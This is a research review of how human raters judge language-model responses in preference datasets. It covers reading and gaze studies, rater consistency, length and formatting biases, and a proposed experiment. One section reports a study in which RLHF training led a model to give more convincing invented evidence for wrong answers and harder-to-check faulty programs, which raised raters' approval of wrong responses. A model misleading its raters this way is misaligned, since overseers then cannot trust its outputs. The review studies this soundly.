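| Dataset | Repeated choices by known raters | Measure of correctness | Length varied separately from quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Yes | None | No |
| PRISM | Yes | None independent of the raters | No |
| Elhassan and colleagues' medical comparisons | Yes, about 36 per clinician | Ratings by the same clinicians | No |
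| Mikhailov and colleagues' seven languages | Yes, about 150 per annotator | Judgements by the same annotators | No |
| JudgmentBench | Yes, but only 12 lawyers in the follow-up | Quality levels set in advance | Partly, in the follow-up |

Arena has far more votes than any of these, but no measure of whether the answers are correct. PRISM's advantage is that raters also scored how much attributes such as factuality had mattered to their choice of the best response (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). An analyst could check whether the people a model places in the zero class are the ones who gave factuality a low score.

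JudgmentBench comes closest to the right design because it makes the better response longer in some comparisons and shorter in others. But its twelve lawyers are too few to estimate what share of lawyers ignore a given attribute, and its quality levels are not error counts.

For now, it is probably most practical to test layout instead of correctness. A program can count lists and headings, and Community Alignment has repeated choices by raters who disagree strongly about them. An analyst could run most of the sequence on that dataset to find out how many raters ignore layout. But raters can see layout at a glance, so the analyst would learn little about attributes that take work to check.

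### Asking the same rater twice

A simpler check is to give raters the same item again. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, where raters score responses from 1 to 100. They found 683 cases in which the same rater had scored responses to nearly identical prompts. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these cases (20%).

That figure probably overstates the inconsistency, because the two responses were identical in only 65 of the 136 cases. In the others, the rater may have liked one response better. Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the set to 44 cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were the same. One rater had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases, mostly because the content gave no reason for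 one. Raters saw several responses together, so a score may also have depended on the other responses on the screen.

Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of prompts' harmfulness. When 100 raters judged pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. The more consistent half of the raters also rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, so removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were only random noise, removing it should have made the averages more precise without shifting them in one direction.

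Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. For choices between responses, it could make a length bias worse. In the running example, a rater who weighs correctness against length picks the correct answer 62% of the time, so they would repeat their verdict on only 53% of pairs shown twice. A rater who ignores correctness picks the longer answer 73% of the time and would repeat their verdict on 61% of pairs, while one who always picks the longer answer would repeat it on all of them.

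If a developer kept only raters who gave the same verdict twice on one such pair, the share who ignore correctness would rise from 40% to 43%. If the developer required consistency on five such pairs, only 6% of raters would remain, and 57% of them would ignore correctness. The correct answer would then win 42% of the time instead of 48%.

Repeating pairs works better for finding raters who ignore the responses altogether. When one response is obviously better, a rater who cares about quality should almost always make the same choice both times, while one who chooses at random will do so only about half the time. A developer who wants to filter raters should therefore repeat only pairs with an obvious winner.

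## What raters read and what they say they considered

A vote for a wrong answer doesn't show whether the rater read the sentence containing the mistake. Researchers have sought more direct evidence by recording where people look as they compare responses and by asking them what they considered.

### Watching people compare responses

Good eye trackers are expensive and need a laboratory, so *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tracks the mouse instead. The rating page blurs all the text, and raters reveal words by moving the pointer over them. The pointer's path shows which words a rater uncovered, in what order and for how long. The resulting dataset, PreferRead, covers 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF.

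Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, also recorded mouse activity, but left the text readable and estimated each person's gaze from a webcam. For their dataset, IFLLM, users picked a topic they wanted to know more about, asked at least three questions and rated every answer.

In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used a laboratory eye tracker to record how participants read replies from OASST1, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked.

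| | PreferRead | IFLLM | OASST-ETC |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 300 online workers | 59 online workers | 24 people with at least a master's degree |
| Comparisons | 1,000 pairs, three raters each | 695 side-by-side tasks | 360 pairs, up to three raters each |
| Display | Side by side, blurred | Side by side (or a single response) | One response after the other |
| Average or typical text | About 140 words | Varied, some needing a scroll bar | About 58 words |

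### How far people read

PreferRead counts a word as read if the pointer rests on it for at least 160 milliseconds. By that measure, raters read 55% of the words in the responses and 59% of those in the prompts. Even careful readers spend almost no time on words like "a" and "the", so these percentages don't necessarily mean that raters read carelessly. Participants in the laboratory also looked directly at only about half of the words.

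It matters more which words people skip. De Langis and colleagues found that raters rarely skipped words at the start of a response but skipped more and more as it went on. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the response they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. (These counts must use a narrower definition than the 55% figure, which would leave about 60 words unread in a typical response.)

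De Langis and colleagues suspect that raters often recognise the worse response early and don't bother to finish it. But stopping early could also cause the rejection, because a rater who gives up on a response halfway through misses any good advice at the end.

Users in IFLLM also paid attention mostly to the early part of a response. When a response was short, they soon reached the end and reread it, but they spent more of their time near the beginning of longer ones. Chang and colleagues sorted the individual gaze records into typical patterns and found several quite different kinds of reader. Some read steadily to the end, some read up to a point and then went back, and some barely read the response.

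The participants in these studies probably read more than many ordinary raters do. De Langis and colleagues told participants to read both responses carefully, and dropped the 1.9% of trials in which people had uncovered less than a tenth of the words. Chang and colleagues made users spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation, whereas a visitor to Arena can vote after three seconds. The researchers also checked for workers who had looked at too little of the text, and removed 24 of the original 83 workers after reading the workers' summaries of the conversations.

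Raters can't value the detail in a paragraph they haven't read, so unread endings are a problem for the view that raters choose longer answers because they value the detail. If an unread paragraph still helps a response win, it must do so in some other way, for example by making the answer look thorough. The unread portion in PreferRead is too small to support much of a conclusion, since a rater who skips 16 words of a 140-word response has still read most of the detail. Skipping could matter a great deal for the much longer legal responses in JudgmentBench, but nobody recorded how far the lawyers read.

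### Going back, and hesitating

Raters in PreferRead re-read something in 54% of trials. They re-read the response they eventually chose in 38% of trials, the prompt in 26% and the response they rejected in 25%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% finished on the response they chose. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a final check before submitting. If so, raters were more inclined to check the response they chose than to reconsider the one they rejected.

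Three raters judged each pair, so de Langis and colleagues could also test which reading habits correlated with agreement. Overall agreement was modest (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Raters who agreed were more likely to have re-read something, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two responses and read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word, versus 315 for those who agreed).

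In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) had 30 people compare pairs of AI-generated images. People who had little confidence in a choice switched between the images 0.38 times a second, compared with 0.31 for those who had a lot. The switching rate predicted confidence better than the time people took to choose. Frequent switching seems to indicate a hard comparison, so a developer could use it to find votes that deserve less weight.

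In PreferRead, raters who agreed had read about the same share of the words (58%) as raters who disagreed (57%). De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming does not necessarily harm the quality of ratings.

I don't think agreement between raters can show whether skimming does harm. Two raters who both stop reading before the mistake will both miss it, and may well agree. In the running example, two raters who miss the error and judge by length agree more often than two who see it and weigh it against the length. Somebody would have to check which responses were right to find out whether skimming matters.

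The laboratory results from Lopez-Cardona and colleagues seem at first to contradict the others. Participants spent more time per word on rejected responses than on chosen ones and looked at each word more often. The differences were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Word length can't explain them, because the chosen responses had longer words, which take longer to read.

However, "rejected" in this study means ranked low by earlier volunteers, rather than by the person reading. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues kept the original dataset's labels, which matched their own participants' choices only 58% of the time, so participants preferred many of the "rejected" responses. Weak responses may simply be harder to read. A program that estimates reading times from the text alone also predicted slightly longer times per word for the low-ranked responses. The chosen responses were consistently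 longer, and people may skim a long text faster.

The results are compatible, because a rater can spend more time on each word of a bad response and still read less of it. The laboratory participants also saw one response at a time, so they couldn't abandon a poor one to look at the other response.

### Predicting the choice from the reading

If people read the response they prefer differently, it should be possible to guess their choice by watching them. Chang and colleagues tried this on the 695 side-by-side comparisons in IFLLM, where guessing would be right about half the time:

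| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Text, judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6 without training | 53% |
| Text, judged by a small model trained on the users' choices | 55% |
| Gaze but not mouse | 61% |
| Mouse but not gaze | 63% |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% |

The last three rows come from a random forest, a method that combines many simple decision rules. It used measurements such as how long a user spent on each response and how far down they read, and could also use the responses' lengths. The further a user read into a response, the more likely they were to prefer it, although the effect levelled off. Mouse data was informative partly because people have to point at a long response to scroll through it.

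Length is usually one of the best predictors in a reward model, but here it counted for much less than the measures of reading. It may still matter to users. If longer responses win because people spend more time on them, length adds little to a model that already includes time spent. Chang and colleagues also told the language models, at random, to answer in bullet points, and including this instruction as a predictor did not improve the predictions. With so few comparisons, though, a moderate preference for lists could have gone undetected.

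The nine-point advantage over text amounts to about 60 comparisons and is probably overstated. Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the choices they later predicted. With every measurement, accuracy was 61%. The text model also had only a few hundred comparisons to learn from, although Claude, which needed none, did no better.

A more basic problem is that people's reading may reflect a choice they have already made. Some of the measurements in IFLLM include time users spent filling in the rating form. Even before they answer, people tend to look at whatever they are about to pick. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that people divided their gaze evenly between two images until about a second before they answered, then shifted it towards the one they chose, which got about 80% of their gaze by the moment of the decision. Psychologists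 call this a gaze cascade. The last place a person looked was enough to predict 76% of choices.

When Papadopoulos and colleagues left out that final look, which may have little to do with why people chose, the remaining measurements still predicted 68% of choices, so some of the difference arises earlier. Other research they cite suggests that looking at an option can itself make people favour it. So when a rater lingers on the longer response, an analyst can't tell whether the rater lingered because they liked it or came to like it because there was more to read.

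### What a look can prove

A rater can read a wrong date without realizing it is wrong. Eye tracking can't distinguish this rater from one who spotted the mistake but decided that the rest of the answer made up for it. The three datasets don't mark where the errors are, so they can't show how often raters read an error without recognizing it.

People can look at something without noticing it. The review *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making* calls this inattentional blindness and attributes it to attention being elsewhere. It also cites an experiment by Yang, Toubia and de Jong in which participants used up to 20% more of the information about each option when their choices had real consequences for them. Paid raters' choices usually have no such consequences for the raters.

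Not looking at an attribute doesn't prove that it had no influence, either. Van Loo, Nayga and colleagues tested this with 81 coffee buyers in *Using Eye-Tracking to Account for Attribute Non-Attendance in Choice Experiments*. Each buyer made eight choices between two packets of coffee, with the option of buying neither. The packets differed in price and in four labels, such as Fair Trade and USDA Organic, and an eye tracker recorded what the buyers looked at.

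The first difficulty was deciding what counts as ignoring something. The researchers had to pick a rule more or less arbitrarily, and the estimated rate of non-attendance depended heavily on it. If one look counted as attention, buyers ignored the price in 10% of choices and each label in 28–30%. If two looks were necessary, they ignored the price in 25–41% and each label in 52–60%.

Van Loo and colleagues then estimated separate weights for attributes that buyers had looked at and attributes they had apparently ignored. They did this for all five attributes under six rules, which gave 30 weights for apparently ignored attributes, and 13 of these were clearly different from zero. Price influenced choices even when buyers had apparently ignored it under all six rules, and the organic label did under five.

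Some of this may be tracking error, but people can also see things without looking directly at them, such as a familiar label or a price in large type. For raters, this applies most to length and layout. Even when all the text is blurred, as in PreferRead, a rater can see how long it is. Records of which words people read can help explain why raters miss errors, but they are nearly useless for telling whether a rater noticed the length.

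Balcombe, Fraser and McSorley (2015), in *Visual Attention and Attribute Attendance in Multi-Attribute Choice Experiments*, found that most respondents to choice surveys looked at most attributes most of the time, and that only a minority systematically failed to look at some of them. Models that infer non-attendance from people's choices often estimate much higher rates of it, perhaps because they also count people who read a number but gave it little or no weight. Grebitus and Roosen found that people sometimes ignored whole options as well as single attributes, much like the IFLLM users who barely read a response.

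### When people say they ignored something

Asking people which attributes they ignored would be simpler, and researchers do this in many choice surveys. When a person reports having ignored an attribute, it is called stated non-attendance.

Hess (2014), in *Impact of unimportant attributes in stated choice surveys*, compared such reports with people's choices. In an online survey, 916 British rail travellers chose eight times among three journeys that differed in fare, travel time and three extras. Hess then asked which of the extras they had ignored. Only 24% said they had considered all three, and 16% said they had considered none. The last two columns give the amounts that their choices implied they would pay for each extra:

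| Extra | Said they ignored it | Value to those who considered it | Value to those who said they ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible ticket | 34% | £4.31 | £1.36 |
| Reserved seat | 30% | £5.67 | £1.11 |
| Free wifi | 66% | £5.02 | £1.00 |

People who said they had ignored an extra still behaved, on average, as if they valued it between a fifth and a third as much as everyone else did. All three values were clearly above zero. Many of these people may have meant that the extra hardly mattered to them. But the averages could also combine two groups. The average for the reserved seat would still be about £1.11 if a fifth of those who said they had ignored it valued it as much as everyone else did, and the rest did not value it at all.

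The reports were useful because they separated people who cared a lot about an extra from people who cared much less. An analyst can reasonably treat "I ignored it" as "it mattered little to me", but setting the weight to exactly zero, as many early studies did, goes too far. Hess also gave each traveller six more choices without the extras they had said they ignored, and found no systematic change in the other weights, which suggests that the unwanted extras had not distracted them. This may not hold for model responses, because an unwanted paragraph takes much longer to get past than an unwanted line in a table.

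Balcombe and colleagues found that the attributes people said they had considered differed substantially from those their eye movements showed they had looked at. But each measure improved the model of people's choices in its own way. This makes sense if eye movements show what information was available to a person and self-reports give some indication of how much they cared about it.

Van Loo and colleagues list several reasons why self-reports go wrong. People forget how they chose, misunderstand the question, or give the answer that sounds most responsible. A single question at the end of a survey also can't capture changes in how people chose during it. Asking after every choice can, but it shows people what the researcher is interested in, which may change what they pay attention to next. The way a survey reaches people may also affect what they report. In *Mode and Frame Matter*, about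 11% of respondents from an internet panel said they had ignored the cost, compared with 24% of people surveyed in another way.

Raters of model responses probably also err in the opposite direction when they report what they considered. A rater who overlooked a factual error can honestly say they considered accuracy, because they thought about it and found nothing wrong. A high factuality score in PRISM may therefore mean only that the rater would have objected to an error if they had noticed one.

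### The reasons raters give

De Langis and colleagues asked raters to explain each choice by picking a reason from a list: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful, or other. The task was to pick the more helpful response, so "more helpful" adds almost no information beyond the choice itself. The list includes brevity but not length, detail or layout. A rater who preferred a response because it was longer would have had to choose "other" or call it more helpful. Whether two raters agreed on a pair of responses was only weakly related to the reasons they gave, and the relationship narrowly missed statistical significance.

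Explanations in raters' own words are more informative. Some raters in Community Alignment wrote why they had preferred a response, and Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 of these explanations with the attributes that their program had identified without seeing the explanations. Each pair of responses differed noticeably on about four attributes. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of these. When Movva and colleagues substituted four random attributes on which the responses did not noticeably differ, 33.3% matched.

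The test is lenient because a vague remark has four chances to match something. If explanations that don't refer to any active attribute still match one a third of the time, only about 41% of the explanations actually referred to one. The rest may mention something the program missed, such as correctness, or be too short to be informative. Movva and colleagues were surprised that the match rate was so high, given how badly people tend to describe their own reasoning.

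A match also doesn't prove that the rater chose a response because of that attribute. The active attributes describe how two responses differ, regardless of which one the rater prefers. A rater who chose on impulse and then looked for something true to say about the chosen response would also produce a match.

People readily explain their choices with reasons that aren't the real ones. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned its position, and they instead described differences in quality that didn't exist.

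Wu asked 50 online raters to choose between two short responses from HH-RLHF in each of 20 trials. After some choices, the page showed raters the response they had selected and asked them to justify it. In four of the 20 trials, it secretly showed them the other response instead. Raters objected to only 9% of these swaps.

In one case, a user asked why Lucifer is called the morning star, and the rater picked a response that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then swapped in the other response, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the rater praised it as "specific and accurate". Other raters wrote justifications that fitted the response they had chosen, or that were too general to fit either one in particular. When raters didn't notice a swap, their justifications were about as long as those they wrote for their actual choices, and took about as much time.

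The 9% figure probably exaggerates how oblivious raters were. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the rater explicitly said that this was not the response they had selected. Eleven raters did so at least once, and another nine described the swaps only in a questionnaire at the end. Some of them may have taken the first swap for a glitch and carried on. The page also showed one response without its label, so raters had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had just picked. Many of the choices may have been close, since the raters agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time.

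The experiment shows that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of what decided the vote. The praise for the planet Lucifer refers to a real difference between the two responses, so it might well have counted as a match in Movva and colleagues' test, even though that rater had chosen the other response. The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, because a rater can have a good reason for choosing a response, forget it within seconds, and write a different reason when asked.

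## What happens when the responses or the rating task are changed

Raters' explanations are unreliable, but researchers can find out what sways a vote by changing one thing about the responses, the raters or the task and seeing whether the votes change. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) concludes from votes on the French site compar:IA that ordinary voting data can't replace such experiments. Models that used more bold type, lists and headings had higher ratings there, but users may have liked either the formatting or the better answers that came with it.

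### Mistakes in long and short answers

Wu and Aji (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Style Over Substance*. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways and corrected the results by hand. Some answers were accurate, some contained factual errors, and some had spelling or grammar mistakes typical of English learners. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and about 50 words. Crowd workers compared every kind with every other, and 20 experts, all with at least a master's degree, judged a sample of 200 comparisons.

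The table gives some of the ratings, which work like chess ratings. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Grammar mistakes, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major factual errors, 50 words | 937 | 832 |

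Crowd workers rated a long answer with major errors above a short correct one. Based on their ratings, the long answer would win 58% of votes between the two. Based on experts' ratings, the short correct answer would win 69%.

Crowd workers gave correctness less weight relative to length than experts did. Averaged over all the answers, their penalty for brevity was about 60% of the experts', while their penalty for major errors was only about 21% of the experts'. Noisier ratings alone can't explain this, since noise should have reduced both penalties by the same proportion. The experts' ratings are rough, because each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons, but the difference is large.

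Lack of knowledge can't fully explain the result. One answer with major errors advised people under stress to drink ten cups of coffee a day and take up "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. Most adults would doubt that advice if they read it. The website let crowd workers vote after 20 seconds, but two 100-word answers take about 50 seconds to read. The result fits the view that many raters ignore correctness, at least when nothing makes them check it. It could also mean that raters noticed the bad advice and didn't mind, but a later part of the same study makes this less likely.

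### Confident wording

Errors may also be harder to notice when a response sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by giving models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowd workers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked the errors in each response. The researchers carefully checked a smaller set themselves to estimate how many responses actually contained errors.

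| Tone | Crowd workers found factual errors in | Researchers found factual errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Authoritative responses contained factual errors about twice as often as cautious ones, yet crowd workers reported errors in them less than a third as often. These figures exclude refusals.

A preference for confident answers can't directly explain this, because the crowd workers were asked to mark errors and had no reason to let a pleasant tone make up for one. They must have missed the errors or failed to recognise them, which supports the view that raters don't attend to errors. However, cautious responses also tended to be shorter and contained fewer claims, so some of the difference may come from having less to check. The researchers' own percentages are based on at most about 60 responses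 for each tone.

When Hosking and colleagues asked models to use long words and technical terms, crowd workers reported factual errors about as often as when they asked for simple language. The researchers' own checks found somewhat fewer errors in the complex responses.

### Padding, jargon and lists

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to make pairs of responses that differed in only one attribute, such as length, jargon or structure. A language model rewrote a response to add the attribute, then rewrote the result to remove it. Raters compared the two rewritten versions, so if the first rewrite had also smoothed out a clumsy sentence, both versions would probably contain the smoother one.

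For each attribute, three raters judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority judgment counted. The researchers gave the same pairs to reward models. The table leaves out pairs without a clear majority.

| Version with more | Raters preferred it | Reward models preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | About 90% | About 90% |
| Length | 34% | 60% |
| Jargon | 21% | 48% |

Raters chose the structured version about nine times out of ten, although the information was meant to be the same. This supports the view that raters want structure. A formatting effect this large can't come only from better models using more lists.

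When a rewrite added words and was meant to change nothing else, raters chose the shorter version about two-thirds of the time. In most preference datasets, raters favour longer responses. With only 89 usable pairs, the true share could be between about 56% and 76%, but it is very unlikely that these raters favoured length for its own sake.

The padding changed more than the length of the responses. In one example, it turned a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise into a long, stilted one with extra details about jogging and cortisol, so raters may have disliked the style more than the length. They also had to justify each choice in detail and usually had little text to read, which gave them a reason and the time to notice that the extra words added nothing, something a visitor comparing two pages of text might miss.

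Yang and colleagues' lawyers, by contrast, no longer preferred the excellent response when the weaker one was made longer. But the language model that wrote those longer versions was free to add legal analysis, while Bharadwaj and colleagues told theirs to change only the length. Both results make sense if raters mainly want the content that longer responses usually add. They would also make sense if raters discount padding in short answers but rely on length when answers run to several pages.

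Ordinary preference data can be misleading about how raters respond to jargon. In a sample of the data used to train the reward models, when only one response contained jargon, that response won 54% of the time. When the two responses differed in little else, it won only 21% of the time. Raters probably put up with jargon in responses that were better in other ways. A reward model trained on such data can learn to reward the jargon.

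People were about evenly split on responses that flattered the user, but the language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges chose the flattering version 75–85% of the time. Developers therefore can't assume that results from automated judges also hold for people.

In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people compared scientific texts with versions improved by a language model. They tended to prefer the improved versions, especially for clarity and excitement, although a substantial share of the originals won. Because the rewrites changed many things at once, the comparison can't show which changes readers liked. But it suggests that people can value a difference in style when the underlying research is the same.

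### Responses trained to win approval

The experiments so far used instructions to change the responses. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) instead compares a model's responses before and after training on a reward meant to imitate human judgement.

In one task, the model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. Raters could read the story and had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, which raters had ten minutes to test. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could count how often raters approved a wrong one. For the story questions, they tried two rewards, one learned from Arena's votes and the other from people's judgements of similar arguments.

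| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong responses approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly improved. After training, the model gave more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence for wrong answers. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters thought of.

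The raters did not put in less effort after training. They used the full three minutes on the stories both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs after training (558 seconds, compared with 540). They were also paid more for being right, earning $3 for a correct judgement about a story and $1.50 for a wrong one. As in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, they judged only correctness, so they weren't trading it off against other attributes. The training made errors harder to find or, in Xing's terms, made the difference between right and wrong more hidden. This supports the view that difficulty lowers the weight raters give to correctness.

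The time limit probably contributed. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, and a person who reads 240 words a minute gets through 720 in three minutes. Raters therefore had to rely partly on the argument they were given. But Wen and colleagues gave every rater the same limit, so their results can't show how much extra time would have helped.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what the study shows about training. They found that its code cut the stories so short during training that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was not given any of the story. The model being trained therefore usually couldn't find the right answer and wasn't rewarded for finding it, which left it little to learn except how to sound convincing.

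When they used a newer model, gave it and the reward model the full story, and let the newer model reason before answering, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only the case with Arena votes, not the part with human raters. They accept that training on human feedback can give models a reason to mislead people, but think Wen and colleagues greatly overestimated the effect.

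This criticism matters more for developers than for the question of what raters attend to. Whatever went wrong in training, the model produced persuasive wrong answers, and people with money at stake approved most of them. But the 70% figure describes raters facing unusually persuasive errors, and raters may catch more of the errors made by a model that has had a fair chance to learn the right answers.

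### Comparing, scoring and checking one attribute at a time

Developers can also keep the responses the same and change the rating task. In JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues had 51 practising lawyers judge responses to legal tasks in two ways. The lawyers picked the better of two responses for some tasks and, for others, scored each response with a rubric of specific points that legal experts had written for that task.

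| | Comparing | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |
| Higher-quality response came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation with the intended ranking | 0.91 | 0.15 |

The correlation is much higher than one might expect from a 66.9% success rate because it pools many judgements. The lawyers made an average of 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels on each task. If each judgement has a 66.9% chance of being right, the majority of 17 judgements is right about 93% of the time.

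A checklist didn't help the lawyers compare responses, but the checklist itself may have been the problem. The better and the worse response got the same score on about three-quarters of the rubrics' points. The researchers had varied broad qualities, such as depth of analysis and handling of ambiguity, which a list of specific points may not capture. The checklist's failure to help therefore doesn't show that the lawyers had already noticed everything when they compared responses.

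Length may explain much of the advantage of comparisons over rubric scores, since it accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the excellent responses. By the same estimate, those responses would have won about 57% of the time at equal length, only slightly more than the 54.2% for rubric scores. This comparison is rough because the follow-up experiment left out some pairs of quality levels, and longer responses may also get higher rubric scores.

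Yang and colleagues suggest that comparisons may be faster partly because lawyers take shortcuts, such as favouring the longer response. They caution that the length effect may not be a bias, though, because good legal work often deals with exceptions and fine distinctions, which take space to explain.

A developer could instead ask raters about each attribute separately, as Wu and Aji did for accuracy, helpfulness and language. Based on crowd workers' comparisons of accuracy, the short correct answers had an Elo rating of 963 and the short answers with major errors had 955, so the correct answers would win only 51% of the time. Based on the experts' comparisons, the ratings were 1040 and 787, so the correct answers would win 81% of the time.

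This is evidence against the explanation that crowd workers noticed the errors but didn't mind them. A rater who sees an error but cares more about other things should still mark the answer down when asked to rate only accuracy. Most of these raters apparently either missed the errors or didn't answer the question they were asked. They also rated correct 100-word answers as more accurate than correct 50-word ones. They may have treated length as a sign of accuracy, or let their general impression of an answer affect every rating they gave it.

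Hosking and colleagues found that raters' general impressions of a response affected their judgments of its factual accuracy. They sometimes showed raters a response that the model had written to a different request. Raters marked these responses as containing more factual errors, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false and the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

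Asking raters about errors can also change their overall scores. One group in that study checked each response against a list of errors before scoring it, while another gave only an overall score. The first group's scores were more closely related to almost every kind of error. Perhaps the list drew attention to problems that raters would otherwise have ignored, or perhaps raters who had just ticked several errors felt they had to give a low score. Either way, a developer who adds a checklist should expect it to change the scores as well as provide more information about them.

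### Showing raters what they can't easily see

If raters neglect correctness because it is hard to check, a developer could do some of the checking for them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple driving game instead of text. Participants compared two short routes on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal.

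There is more than one sensible way to compare such routes. A person can add up the points each route has earned so far, or judge how far each falls short of the best possible driving. A route that collects a coin while heading away from the goal may do well by the first method and badly by the second. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted people to follow whichever method the training program assumed, and tried three ways to bring this about:

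- They showed participants the relevant totals for each route. Choices then closely followed either method.
- They trained participants to use one of the methods. This also worked well for both.
- They only reworded the question. This helped, but the effect was statistically significant for some methods and settings and not for others.

The first result suggests that people often ignore information because it takes effort to work out. Participants could have calculated the totals from the rules of the game, but they relied on the totals much more when the screen showed them. This fits the view that hard comparisons change how people choose. However, people may also follow a displayed number because they assume the researchers want them to.

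A fact-checking aid could have the same strength and weakness. If it marked a sentence as false, most raters would probably take that into account, even when the aid was wrong. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present their display only as a proof of concept, because a developer normally doesn't have the totals. A developer who already knew which responses were correct would have less need for raters.

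Training is more practical, but it may not carry over to new material. For one of the methods, participants' choices did not follow their training when they had to apply it to a different domain. The researchers suspect that the exercise was too tiring. Training on recipe questions might therefore do little for someone who later rates tax advice.

### Crossing length, correctness and difficulty

These experiments mostly change one thing at a time, and several ask raters to judge correctness instead of choosing the response they prefer. An experiment that varied length, correctness and difficulty together would separate the four explanations much better. Each pair would contain a reference response, always correct, and a test response that varies as follows:

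| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Error in the test response | None, near the beginning, near the end |
| Length of the test response | Same as the reference, 200 words longer with useful detail, 200 words longer with padding |
| Wording of both responses | Plain, dense |

That makes 18 kinds of pair. Useful detail and padding have to be separate because the results of Bharadwaj and Yang suggest that raters treat them differently. The researchers should also include some pairs in which the reference is longer, or raters could learn to distrust the longer response.

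The position of an error matters because raters skip more words towards the end of a response. The researchers would move the same false sentence between an early and a late position, so that the errors are equally serious. Suppose raters with the weights from the running example always notice an early error but miss a late one 40% of the time, in which case they judge by length. If the response with the error is 200 words longer, the correct response would win 62% of the time when the error is early and 48% when it is late.

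A response might lose fewer votes for a late error than for an early one either because raters miss the late error or because they think the end of a response is less important. To test this, researchers can show the same pairs, with the errors marked and explained, to a second group of raters chosen at random. If responses then lose as many votes for late errors as for early ones, the first group probably missed the late errors.

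The four explanations make different predictions:

| View | When errors are unmarked | When errors are marked |
|---|---|---|
| Raters weigh everything | An error costs votes at every length. Useful detail can make up for it. | Little changes. |
| Raters ignore some attributes | Some raters' choices don't depend on errors at all. | They change if the raters had missed the errors, but not if they don't care about them. |
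| Raters decide on one attribute and stop | For raters who put length first, errors matter only when the responses are equally long. | Little changes for them, unless marking the errors also changes which attribute they put first. |
| Hard comparisons change how raters choose | An error costs fewer votes in dense or longer text, but the length effect doesn't shrink with it. | Most of the difference between easy and hard pairs disappears. |

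About 190 choices for each position of the error would usually be enough to detect the difference between 62% and 48%. With 200 raters in each group and one pair of each kind per rater, the experiment would produce 7,200 choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid $1 per comparison of short responses. At that rate, the choices would cost about $7,200, plus fees and the work of writing the responses, and longer responses would cost more to compare.

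Eighteen choices per rater would be enough to estimate average effects, but not to identify reliably which raters ignore errors and which put length first. To identify them, each rater should judge at least two pairs of each kind, on different topics. The researchers should spread the pairs over several sessions, because tired raters may check less, and randomise their order, so that a difference between early and late pairs isn't mistaken for an effect of length or difficulty.
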